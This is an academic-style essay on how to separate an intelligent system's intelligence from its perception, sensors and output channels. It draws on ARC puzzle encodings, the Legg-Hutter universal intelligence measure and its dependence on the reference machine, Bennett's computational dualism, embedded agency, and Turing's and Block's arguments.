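# Where intelligence ends and perception begins: separating a system's intelligence from its senses, inputs and outputs

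## Senses, perception, representation: the places where a line can be drawn

Psychologists and computer scientists generally use the word *intelligence* for a capacity to learn, reason and solve problems. *Perception* is the processing that turns raw signals, like the light falling on an eye or the readings of a camera, into something a person, animal or machine can use, such as objects and their positions. Few people would say that a short-sighted mathematician becomes less intelligent when she takes off her glasses. But others can judge her intelligence only by how she responds to what reaches her, so her mark will drop if her exam is printed too small. The same difficulty arises with a rat in a maze and with an AI model that answers questions about a picture, so anyone discussing a system's intelligence must first say what counts as part of the system.

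Researchers in artificial intelligence call the system under study the *agent*, and everything it interacts with the *environment*. At each step the agent receives one signal, an *observation*, and sends one, an *action*. Applying these terms requires first choosing where the agent stops and the environment starts.

### From world to behaviour

A pedestrian stepping off the kerb in front of a self-driving car is a *physical event*. The car's *sensors* are a camera, which receives light from his coat, and a detector, which receives reflected laser pulses. They produce *raw signal*, long arrays of brightness values and distances in which nothing has yet been identified as a man. *Perception* picks out an upright moving shape from these numbers and works out where it is. The result goes into a *representation*, a running description of the road in some internal form: pedestrian, eight metres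 ahead, walking left. By *reasoning* on that description, the system concludes that he will be in the lane within a second, and its *choice of action* is to brake. The brakes are the *output device*. The *effect* is that the car slows down, although on ice it may not.

*What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026), written for engineers, groups the same links into four functions: perceiving, assessing the situation, deciding and executing. It divides perceiving into two parts, extracting features from the sensor data and using them to update a model of the world.

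A sensor can lose information about the world, and a command can fail to have its intended effect. *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering* (LaValle, Center and colleagues, 2023) describes the sensor as a function h, so that a state of the world x produces the observation y = h(x). Usually many states produce the same observation. A single camera, for example, can give the same image of a small object nearby and a large one far away. The set of all states that could have caused y is its preimage, h⁻¹(y). Whatever is behind the sensor has to work with that set and its memory of earlier observations, because it has no access to x itself. *Agents and Environments*, a textbook section on the design of agents, gives the example of a program that issues a command to buy 12 rolls of paper at $2.10. The purchase may fail because the store has run out or the price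 has changed.

The middle of the chain is harder to divide. LaValle and colleagues describe an agent in its world with a loop of equations, where k counts the steps, ι is the agent's internal state and u its action:

- yₖ = h(xₖ): the sensor delivers an observation.
- ιₖ = φ(ιₖ₋₁, uₖ₋₁, yₖ): the agent updates its internal state.
- uₖ = π(ιₖ): the agent's policy picks an action.
- xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ): the world changes.

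The function φ covers everything from finding edges in an image to drawing conclusions about what is there. The mathematics does not define a point inside φ where perception stops and reasoning begins.

In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Pei Wang, who designs a reasoning system called NARS, draws a line between *sensation* and *perception*. Sensation registers the signals a system can recognise, and perception reorganises them and relates them to what is already in memory. Sensation depends heavily on the kind of signal, such as light or sound, while perception works in much the same way for all of them. In Wang's account, perception basically follows the same logic as putting things into categories, so it looks a good deal like thinking.

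### One puzzle in three forms

The same puzzle can enter this chain at different points, as ARC puzzles show. François Chollet published the first set, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only *core knowledge*, the basic assumptions about objects, space, number and agents that developmental psychologists find in young children. *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a puzzle named "Recolor by size", in which grey objects turn green, red or blue depending on whether they cover two, three or four cells.

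A small grid of that kind could hold three grey bars on black: an upright bar of three cells, an upright bar of two, and a flat bar of four along the bottom. As a coloured picture it needs no further description. In digits, with 0 for black and 5 for grey, it looks like this:

```
0 5 0 0 5 0
0 5 0 0 5 0
0 5 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0
5 5 5 5 0 0
```

And as a list of objects, with each cell given by row and column:

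```
object 1: colour 5, size 3, cells (1,2) (2,2) (3,2)
object 2: colour 5, size 2, cells (1,5) (2,5)
object 3: colour 5, size 4, cells (5,1) (5,2) (5,3) (5,4)
```

A solver given the picture must find the cells, tell grey from black, join neighbouring grey cells into bars, count the cells in each bar, and notice that the colour in the answer corresponds to the count. People see the bars without noticing the steps that came before.

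With digits, the solver no longer has to find cells or tell colours apart, but still has to join the cells into bars, which is harder when reading the digits in order. The flat bar is an unbroken run at places 25 to 28, but the cells of the tallest bar are at places 2, 8 and 14, with pieces of the other upright bar in between. Xu and colleagues traced many failures of GPT-4, the language model they tested in 2023, to this scattering of upright objects. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) print one puzzle both as a picture and as digits and remark that the digits make it far more difficult for humans, though they present this as the observation that prompted their work, not as a measured result.

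ARC Prize's official description, *ARC AGI 2*, describes the cells as integers from 0 to 9 that are "visualized as colors". The digits are therefore the original form, and the picture is a translation for human eyes, so a person who sees the picture has also had some help.

The object list leaves the solver the least to perceive. The cells are already grouped into objects and counted, so the solver only has to compare the lists and see that colour depends on size. GPT-4 solved 23 of 50 puzzles when given such lists, and 13 when given the grids as text. The lists came from ARGA, a program that Yudong Xu, Elias Khalil and Scott Sanner presented in *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2022). ARGA turns a grid into a graph whose nodes are objects, then searches for the rule. Xu and colleagues kept only the object-finding step and gave its output to the language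 model.

But finding the objects takes judgment. Two grey cells that touch only at a corner could count as one object or two. *Generalized Planning for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2024) allows both groupings and gives an example in which only the grouping that keeps such cells separate is reasonable. For each puzzle, Xu and colleagues supplied the grouping that ARGA had selected as best for generating the solution, so part of the solving may have been done before the language model saw the list of objects.

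Wang and colleagues guard against such leaks in their own experiments by having each image described separately, so that no description can draw on a comparison between grids. They use *perception* for recognizing meaningful objects in raw visual input and *reasoning* for finding patterns among those objects. They split an ARC puzzle into four steps: perceive the examples, infer the rule, perceive the test grid, and apply the rule. Mistakes in one step can cause mistakes in later ones. A solver that sees two bars where there are three may infer a wrong rule even if its reasoning is sound, and the finished grid will not show whether the error came from perception or reasoning.

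A system also has to output its answer. Under ARC Prize's rules, the solver chooses the height and width of the output grid and fills in every cell, and a single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. When Xu and colleagues tried an early version of GPT-4 that could take in images but not draw them, they had to rebuild its answers by hand from its written descriptions.

### Where the line can fall

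An intelligent system can therefore begin and end in several places. The table lists the main candidates from the outside inwards, ending with one that applies only to AI models. A *harness* is the software around an AI model that feeds it observations, carries out its actions and controls what the model keeps between steps.

| Line drawn at | Inside the intelligent system | What reaches it from outside |
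|---|---|---|
| Skin or casing | Sensors, perception, reasoning, choice of action, muscles or motors | Light, sound, contact |
| Sensor | Everything from raw signal to command | Pixel values, nerve impulses |
| Perceptual stage | Building a description, reasoning, choice of action | Features or objects already picked out |
| Representation | Reasoning and choice of action | A finished description in the system's own internal form |
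| AI model or harness | Either the trained model alone, or the model together with its harness | For the model alone, whatever the harness passes on; for the two together, whatever the task sends |

Drawing the line at an agent's skin is harder to justify once the agent picks something up. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) borrows the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, which can count as part of what the person uses to observe and act, depending on the activity. Software often has no casing at which to draw the line. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) points out that in a simple learning program written as one series of instructions, it is not always clear which parts of the code are the agent and which are the environment.

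LaValle and colleagues draw the line behind the sensor, around an internal "brain", and count the agent's physical body as part of the external world. Pei Wang draws the line further in. He counts NARS as fully intelligent in its basic form, which receives sentences in a formal language called Narsese, and assigns cameras and arms to the "plus" in what he calls NARS+. Such devices still matter in his account. *A General Theory of Intelligence* holds that any system's environment consists only of the states its input and output devices can recognise, so two systems with the same core but incompatible sensors may end up with beliefs and concepts that hardly overlap.

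Xu and colleagues write that when the harness, here ARGA, supplies the objects, one should think of the combined "ARGA+LLM" system as tackling the task, not the language model alone. This matters for any published score, because changing the harness can change the score while the model stays the same.

### Sutton and Barto's rule

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards, needs a working boundary between agent and environment because its mathematics starts from those two. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018, chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*), treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment.

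A robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensing hardware fall outside the agent, because the agent cannot freely set the force a motor delivers or the image a camera produces. A person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs fall outside for the same reason. Rewards are also outside the agent, even when the body itself computes them, because they define the task, and an agent that could change them freely would have no task left. The line marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. An agent can understand what lies beyond the line and still find its task hard, just as a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it.

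Perception can fall on either side of the boundary between agent and environment. Sutton and Barto allow the signal that reaches the agent to consist of direct sensor readings or of symbolic descriptions of the objects in a room. One of their examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It has components for interpreting its sensors, for navigating and for moving its arm, but the learning agent is told only whether the battery is high or low. The agent then chooses whether to search, to wait for someone to bring a can or, when the battery is low, to go and recharge. Interpreting the sensors therefore counts as part of the environment. In an exercise about the output side, Sutton and Barto ask whether a driver's actions are muscle twitches, movements of the wheel and pedals, the torque of the tyres on the road, or decisions about where to go. They also ask whether there is any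 fundamental reason to prefer one answer or whether it is a free choice. In the same chapter, they say that the boundary can be drawn in different places for different purposes.

Even when we are free to choose where to draw the line, the choice has consequences. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers programs that learn to play Atari games from the screen, usually after the image has been shrunk. We can count the shrinking as the environment's last step or the agent's first, and the program behaves identically either way, but the theory about the program changes. Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations and a single available action, which earns 1 in one situation and 0 in the other. The learner does not distinguish the situations and predicts 0.5 for both.

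If the two situations are merged outside the agent, there is just one situation, with a random reward that averages 0.5. The prediction is exactly right, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5. If they are merged inside the agent, the prediction is off by 0.5 each time, so the mean squared error is 0.25. The theorem's guarantee is reduced by twice the square root of that error, which comes to 1, so it drops to −0.5. The data, the program and the reward it actually earns are the same in both cases.

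Abel and colleagues go further and argue that agency, a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, exists only relative to a frame. The frame consists of four choices: where the system's boundary lies, and what counts as the source of an action, as a meaningful goal and as adaptation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of perspective, so that it could no longer serve as an objective feature of a system. The objection has less force against the boundary alone, because two people who draw the line differently are talking about two different systems, each of which may have definite properties. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary might differ in kind from the other choices for this reason, and they base their argument on all four. They leave open whether it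 also applies to intelligence.

### Three questions that look like one

Choosing a boundary does not settle how perception and intelligence are related. An engineer can leave the can-collecting robot's vision outside the agent for convenience and still believe that no real intelligence could do without vision. That belief might answer any of three questions: whether perception is part of what intelligence is (*constitution*), whether a system needs perception to become intelligent (*development*), and whether a test can establish how intelligent a system is separately from how well it perceives (*measurement*).

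Constitution and development are especially easy to confuse. Chalmers (2024) separates them for the related subject of thought in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* He examines and rejects the thesis that thinking requires *having had* the capacity to sense, at some time up to the present. A different thesis would require that capacity, or something like it, now. He also notes that when philosophers today describe thought as grounded in the senses, they usually mean that sensing helps to make up the thought, whereas cognitive scientists sometimes mean only that it was among the causes. "Sensing" can refer to input from outside, to felt experience or to picture-like representation. These don't always occur together, since mental imagery needs no input and a digital sensor need not produce anything picture-like. If input alone is enough, the text that enters a language model might count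 as a sort of sense.

Suppose a woman learns geometry from drawings and could not have learned it any other way. At thirty she loses her sight, but she continues to prove theorems. She needed vision to acquire the skill, but vision is not part of the skill she has now, although she may still use visual imagery. She would score zero on a test of printed diagrams because she could not see them, so the score would not measure her geometry. Reading the same problems aloud might show what she can do, but someone would have to check that the spoken and printed versions are equally difficult.

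## Mathematical definitions that take the channels as given

Averaging over every possible test might avoid the need to check whether two tests, such as spoken and printed geometry problems, are equally hard. Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to do this with a single formula in *Universal Intelligence*. They condensed existing definitions of intelligence, mostly from psychologists, into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Then they expressed each part of the sentence mathematically.

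### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent π, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments μ in a set E.

- π is the agent, a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. A program, a look-up table or a person pushing buttons on a keyboard could all carry out such a rule.
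- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ on a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program and that someone has to choose beforehand. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K because a short loop prints it. A long random string usually needs a program about as long as itself.
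- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of program length halves it.

The weights have to be unequal because E is infinite. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. If a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58. An agent that generally bets on simple patterns will do well in simple environments, which have the largest weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

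IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter place it below a simple learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations. The highest possible Υ belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier. At each step, AIXI takes all the environments that fit its history, weights them by simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general. For the same reason, the formula is a definition and not a test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on a version that a computer could estimate, and noted that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

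### Where perception goes

Legg and Hutter illustrate their set-up with a game. A player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. In the mathematical version, the agent's action is its guess (0, 1 or 2) and its observation is the number of heads. The agent receives this number directly, whereas a person would have to find the coins, tell heads from tails and count the heads.

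The formula has no term for that work. Observations and actions are symbols from finite sets, and the agent receives its observations ready-made from the environment. Legg and Hutter use "perception" to mean the signal itself, an observation together with a reward, rather than any processing of it.

Poor perception would still lower an agent's Υ. E contains every environment a computer could simulate, so besides the coin game that reports a number, it contains one that sends a camera image of the table, pixel by pixel if necessary, and another that sends the same image upside down. An agent that cannot find coins in an image will win less in the image versions. But V records only the reward, so nobody could tell from Υ whether the agent lost because it misread the coins or because it never noticed that they were biased. When the environment sends pixels, perception happens somewhere inside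 π, mixed with everything else the agent does, whereas when it sends a count, perception has already happened inside μ.

Legg and Hutter present this indifference as a strength. They wanted a definition that was not limited to any particular set of senses, and they describe theirs as very general about sensors and actuators because all input and output passes over general communication channels. They knew that bodies affect test results. They mention that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through other senses, and that a written test may miss something as simple as poor eyesight, so an expert should examine the person first.

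They write that much of the human brain is set up to process information from human sense organs and is therefore quite specialised, so people might not have very high universal intelligence compared with some learning algorithms, though it is hard to know without experiments. This treats specialisation for certain senses as a limit on the person's intelligence, while the remark about eyesight treats a sensory limit as a source of error that a good tester removes. Both are reasonable, but they put the boundary between intelligence and perception in different places. If the agent is a person at a keyboard, her eyes are part of π, so the short-sighted mathematician becomes less intelligent by this measure when she takes off her glasses.

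### Two environments and two bits

The choice of reference machine also affects the score. Suppose, as a toy case, that there are only two environments, which pose the same puzzle, one as a list of objects and the other as pixels. The reference machine has a built-in command for lists, so the list environment takes a program of 3 bits and the pixel environment one of 5, though real programs would be far longer. An agent that always solves the list version and never the pixel version earns rewards of 1 and 0, so its score is 2^(−3) × 1 + 2^(−5) × 0 = 0.125.

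If the reference machine instead has a built-in command for drawing, and the two lengths are swapped, the same agent scores 2^(−5), or 0.03125, with no change in its behavior. The score of a second agent, which can solve only the pixel version, changes in the opposite direction.

| | Machine with a command for lists | Machine with a command for drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Program length, list environment | 3 bits | 5 bits |
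| Program length, pixel environment | 5 bits | 3 bits |
| Score of the agent that solves only lists | 0.125 | 0.03125 |
| Score of the agent that solves only pixels | 0.03125 | 0.125 |

So the ranking of the two agents depends on the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that such rankings can change with that choice.

They also explain why the effect has a limit. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translating program. If that program is q bits long, switching from one machine to the other can raise an environment's K by at most q bits, and so shrink its weight by a factor of at most 2^q. The length of a translator in the opposite direction limits how much the weight can grow.

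Changing the encoding of the agent's input has the same effect. Suppose an engineer scrambles the agent's observations in every environment, using a reversible scrambler that takes k bits to describe. Each environment then becomes another one already in E, since E contains them all. The agent's new score is therefore the score it would have had without the scrambler if the weights had been distributed differently among the environments. Each weight differs from the old one by a factor of at most about 2^k, up to a constant that depends on the machine. For example, an ARC puzzle uses ten colours, which can be reassigned among themselves in 3,628,800 ways. Specifying an arbitrary reassignment takes about 22 bits, so it could change an environment's weight by a factor of up to about four million.

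These factors are upper bounds, and actual shifts may be much smaller. If all environments shifted equally, no ranking would change. But such bounds are less reassuring here than mathematicians usually find them. An uncertainty of 100 bits in K is negligible for a string of a trillion bits, but most of the weight in Υ falls on the environments with the shortest programs, where 100 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about 10^30.

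### How bad a reference machine can be

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, asked how much damage the worst choice of machine could do. The damage was already known to be small for a system that only predicts a sequence. Changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant, because the system sees the next symbol whatever it guessed and can learn from its mistakes. But an agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it takes. If it never opens a door, it never finds out what is behind it, so a bad initial assumption can last forever.

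They constructed two bad machines. The first alters the agent's output channel. For an agent that lives for m steps and chooses between two actions, 0 and 1, the machine reads the first m bits of every program as a key and uses them to flip some of the agent's actions before these reach the environment. Every key has equal weight, so on average any sequence of actions has the same consequences as any other. Every agent therefore gets the same score, whether it is AIXI or an agent that always repeats a single action.

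The second machine gives a large weight to an environment that looks ordinary as long as the agent follows some fixed course of behaviour, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. An AIXI that starts from these weights will keep to the course unless it already expects almost no reward from it. Because it never departs, it never learns that the real environment would not have punished it. If the course is to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI will be right a third of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

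Rigging the score itself is even easier. One environment could give reward 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and reward 1 forever after any other first action. If this environment gets 99.9% of the weight and all the others share the rest, the weighting still meets the formal conditions for a universal one, because every environment keeps some positive weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent with a different first action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also show that any behaviour a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes with the right choice of machine. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

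These proofs hold within their definitions. They show that bad machines exist, but leave open whether the machines a sensible person would choose are bad.

### The defence from natural machines

Nobody would pick a machine that encrypts the agent's actions, and Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural. On the encrypting machine, every program is at least m bits long. Legg and Hutter had already suggested allowing only very simple reference machines. They expected switching between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, and reported that the order of the simple agents in their examples was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine.

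Markus Müller looked for a precise rule for which universal machines count as natural. He let the machines imitate each other and tried to calculate which is easiest to imitate in the long run, but the calculation has no stable answer. Another possible rule is that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to choosing the standard machine. Their figures also suggest that the rule would not exclude much. Suppose a threat makes AIXI follow a prescribed behaviour whenever it expects more than 0.001 from obeying. The bad machine then needs at most ten extra bits to imitate the good one. For the good machine to imitate the bad one, the program must include a description of the prescribed behaviour, but that description is very short if the behaviour is "do nothing".

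A practical alternative is to choose the test items carefully. The C-Test, which José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague developed in the 1990s, asks people or programs to continue letter sequences such as a, d, g, j. Each item has one continuation that is far simpler than the others, so a modest change of machine doesn't change the right answer. Legg and Hutter credit the test with this advantage, and knew of no other formal definition that had led to a usable test. But test-takers must already be able to tell letters apart.

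The defence succeeds against deliberate sabotage. It helps less with the question of perception, because the machine with a command for lists and the machine with a command for drawing are both natural, and programmers use languages of both kinds every day. Deciding whether a list of objects or an array of pixels is simpler requires a view about what a mind should be given at the outset, and simplicity alone does not provide one.

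### Computational dualism

Michael Timothy Bennett argues in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of machine. René Descartes held that mind and body are separate substances that interact through the pineal gland. Bennett sees the same picture in the idea of an intelligent program that acts on the world through a computer, and calls it *computational dualism*.

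He expresses the argument as three nested functions: the software f₁, the interpreter f₂ that turns software into behaviour, and the reality f₃ in which that behaviour succeeds or fails. Performance is then f₃(f₂(f₁)). The same f₁ behaves differently under a different f₂, so any claim about the performance of f₁ alone is subjective, because it rests on an unstated choice of interpreter. He offers Leike and Hutter's theorems as proof that this choice matters.

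The argument is a loose reading of those theorems, and Bennett himself warns of "significant abuse of notation". Their reference machine sets the weights of the environments, either in AIXI's starting assumptions or in the score, and never runs the agent. In Legg and Hutter's formula, π is a complete rule from histories to actions, so it corresponds to f₂(f₁), the software together with whatever runs it, and not to the software alone. Bennett's point does apply to anyone who attributes a level of intelligence to a file of code, because the file has no behaviour to score until someone decides what will run it, what inputs it will receive and what its outputs will do.

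Bennett's alternative starts with the environment as a set of states and assumes nothing about what is inside them. A *fact* is the set of states in which it holds. A *vocabulary* is the set of facts that some part of the world, such as a particular computer or body, can register or bring about. Bennett calls the resulting system an *abstraction layer* and compares it to a window onto part of the environment. A *statement* is any group of facts from the vocabulary that can hold together. A task consists of inputs, which are incomplete statements, and the correct ways to complete them. A *policy* is a statement that restricts how to complete the inputs, and learning means finding, from a few examples, a policy that also works for the larger task the examples come from.

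Several policies usually fit the examples. Bennett chooses the *weakest*, meaning the one that rules out least, whereas AIXI favours the simplest explanation. He measures weakness by counting the statements that contain the policy. He argues that if all tasks are equally likely, the weakest correct policy is the most likely to generalise to new cases. In his earlier experiments, choosing by weakness instead of simplicity improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500%.

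The theory does not require anyone to choose a reference machine. It includes sensors, interpreter and body as parts of the environment instead of leaving them unmentioned between agent and world. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) uses the theory to prove that all policies are equally simple if the vocabulary contains every possible fact, because any policy, however intricate, can then be expressed as a single fact. Differences in complexity appear only when the vocabulary leaves something out. This supports the suspicion that neither lists nor pixels are simple in themselves.

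But the vocabulary is also a choice, and it affects the result much as the reference machine did. Suppose a world has four states: wet and cold, wet and warm, dry and cold, dry and warm. One device can register "wet", "dry" and "cold" but has no signal for "warm". On this device the statement "cold" has a weakness of 3, because it is part of "cold", "wet and cold" and "dry and cold", while "wet" has a weakness of 2. On a device that registers "wet", "cold" and "warm" but not "dry", the numbers are reversed. So if "cold" and "wet" both fit a learner's examples, which policy it should prefer depends on its sensors.

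Bennett can reply that his upper bound on intelligence covers the best vocabulary as well as the best policy. The bound is highest when the vocabulary contains every fact, which is not an arbitrary choice. But he concedes that no one can build such a system, since real systems have finite vocabularies. For any actual system, somebody still has to say which facts it can register, and that amounts to saying where its channels are. The bound also rests on treating all tasks as equally likely, which Bennett defends on the ground that the environment favors no particular goal. But the set of possible tasks depends on the vocabulary, so a finer vocabulary changes which tasks are treated as equally likely.

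His account does separate a learner's intelligence from its vocabulary. One can ask how well a learner chooses among the policies open to it under a fixed vocabulary, and then how much a different vocabulary would help. Bennett describes the abstraction layer as a bottleneck on intelligence. Both questions have definite answers, but the first can be answered only after the vocabulary is fixed.

### Agents inside their worlds

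All these definitions except Bennett's assume an agent separate from its environment, with a clean channel between them. David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas attacked that assumption in their 2015 paper *Open Ended Intelligence*. They describe intelligence as the process of self-organisation through which distinct agents come to exist, rather than as the competence of a ready-made agent facing a problem given in advance. If they are right, a formula that takes the agent π as its starting point leaves out the process that formed the agent. However, their proposal offers no score for comparing two systems.

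In their 2019 survey *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue that a real agent is made of the same stuff as its environment. It is smaller than the world it has to model, and the world can alter its parts, including the parts that do its reasoning. So there is no fixed function, separate from the agent, that turns its actions into outcomes.

Hutter has since taken up this criticism of his own theory. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and compare it to a video game player who watches the screen, presses buttons, and has no reason to think the game is simulating him. Nothing in the game can overwrite the player. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a case where this outlook fails. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other,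 whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When the other player is a psychological twin who reasons the same way, one's own choice is good evidence about the twin's. AIXI misses this because it assumes that its policy is independent of the environment.

The obvious repair, having the agent explain its own actions as well as its observations, can stop it from learning even a very simple rule. Wyeth and Hutter studied an agent of this type, *joint AIXI*, in an environment where it sends 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the rewards that actually occur falls towards zero, while ordinary AIXI's stays above a fixed positive value. This happens because a hypothesis in the joint version gains weight by predicting the agent's own actions, so one that predicts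 them well can outweigh one that gets the rewards right.

In deriving this failure, Wyeth and Hutter assumed that an adversary picks the actions, but joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. The failure also disappears for deterministic environments once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Wyeth and Hutter view *reflective AIXI*, which other researchers developed, more favorably. It uses a special device that lets the agent reason about machines as powerful as itself, but it still assumes unlimited computing power.

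Joint AIXI no longer assumes that its actions come from outside the world, but it still exchanges symbols from a fixed set, in strict alternation, so the theory gives perception no larger place than before. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went much further in 2012 with a model that has no channels, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter comment that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

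This fits the argument by Abel and colleagues that agency exists only relative to a frame. They give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. It could count as pursuing the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, so some further principle has to rule that goal in or out. Similarly, whether a fixed rule from readings to settings is adaptive depends on whether any change of output counts as adapting or only a change of the rule does. Abel and colleagues describe their case as purely philosophical so far and leave a formal proof to later work.

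Universal intelligence avoids part of this dispute because Υ assigns a score to any rule, whether or not the rule deserves to be called an agent. It still needs a goal and a boundary. The goal comes as a reward from the environment, as in Sutton and Barto's textbook, though Legg and Hutter admit that people interpret events as good or bad internally, as with pain on touching something hot. They say a more accurate framework would have a goal system separate from the agent and the environment.

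Where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn determines whether a sensor fault can change Υ. Suppose the thermostat's thermometer reads three degrees too high. If the thermometer is part of the agent, the fault changes π and can change Υ. If it is part of the environment, Υ stays the same, because the sum already includes every environment with a faulty thermometer.

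## Why accounts of general intelligence leave perception out

Legg and Hutter left the senses out of their formula so that it would apply to any agent. Other writers had separated intelligence from perception long before them, for their own reasons. Alan Turing explained his in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950).

### Turing's typed conversation

Turing wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think with one people could test. In the familiar version of his imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room and tries to tell which is which. The judge cannot see, hear or touch either of them, which Turing considered an advantage because it drew a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities. He did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

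Turing left perception out of his test for intelligence, but he kept an open mind about how a machine might become intelligent. He suggested starting with an abstract activity such as chess, or buying the machine the best sense organs available and teaching it English as one teaches a child, and he thought both were worth trying. He also cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, as proof that education needs only some means of two-way communication between teacher and pupil.

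The typed channel still favours some candidates over others. A machine that has read enough about pears can describe the feel of a ripe one without ever having touched it, while a clever person who cannot read has no way to take part. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) thinks Turing meant the game mainly as a device in a philosophical argument, and that as a test it relies on unreliable judges who have no clear definition of intelligence. Stevan Harnad's later Total Turing Test also requires the candidate to see, move and handle objects as a person does, but Chollet makes the same complaint about it because it still relies on such judges.

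### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block doubted that good answers could establish intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that fits into a test of fixed length. Their machine looks up the conversation so far and sends the reply stored with it. It would converse sensibly throughout the test, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking beforehand.

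Nobody could build such a machine. If the judge had a choice of only 1,000 remarks at each turn, a conversation of 20 turns would need about 10^60 entries. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. If it is possible and unintelligent, then intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, which a judge cannot tell from typed replies.

Adding more inputs and outputs to the test would not reveal it either. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* retells the story with a whole body. Surgeons remove a person's brain, and radio links connect the severed nerves to a computer holding an enormous set of spreadsheets. At each instant, the computer finds the current pattern of signals from the eyes, ears and skin in the first column of the open sheet, sends the muscles the command in the second column, and opens the sheet whose number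 is in the third. The entries are chosen so that the body behaves exactly as before, so it would pass Harnad's test too.

The computer in Block's argument matches an entire sensory pattern and looks up a movement. It never picks out an object, so it has no stage of perception or of reasoning. If the argument works, it shows that behaviour alone doesn't establish either perception or intelligence, so it gives no special reason to leave perception out of intelligence.

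Not everyone accepts that the spreadsheets lack a mind. Pelczar defends a version of the view that a system's cognitive properties depend only on how its outputs depend on its inputs. He puts the input and output surfaces at the brain's sensory and motor neurons and treats the body as the brain's immediate environment. He says the more common view among philosophers is that internal organisation matters too, and that those who hold it would deny, or at least doubt, that the spreadsheets have a mind.

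### Symbols, convenience and Moravec's paradox

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, proposed in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) that general intelligence requires a particular internal organisation, which they called a *physical symbol system*, and that such a system has all the means it needs for intelligent action. A physical symbol system is a machine that creates, copies, changes and destroys structures made of symbols. A structure stands for an object if it enables the system to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object.

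Their definition thus requires some connection between symbols and the world, but it does not explain how a system gets from the light reflected by a cup to a symbol for the cup. This omission caused no trouble for many programs of the period, because the programmers supplied the symbols themselves. A chess program could start from a statement that a white knight stood on a certain square, without having to recognise a knight.

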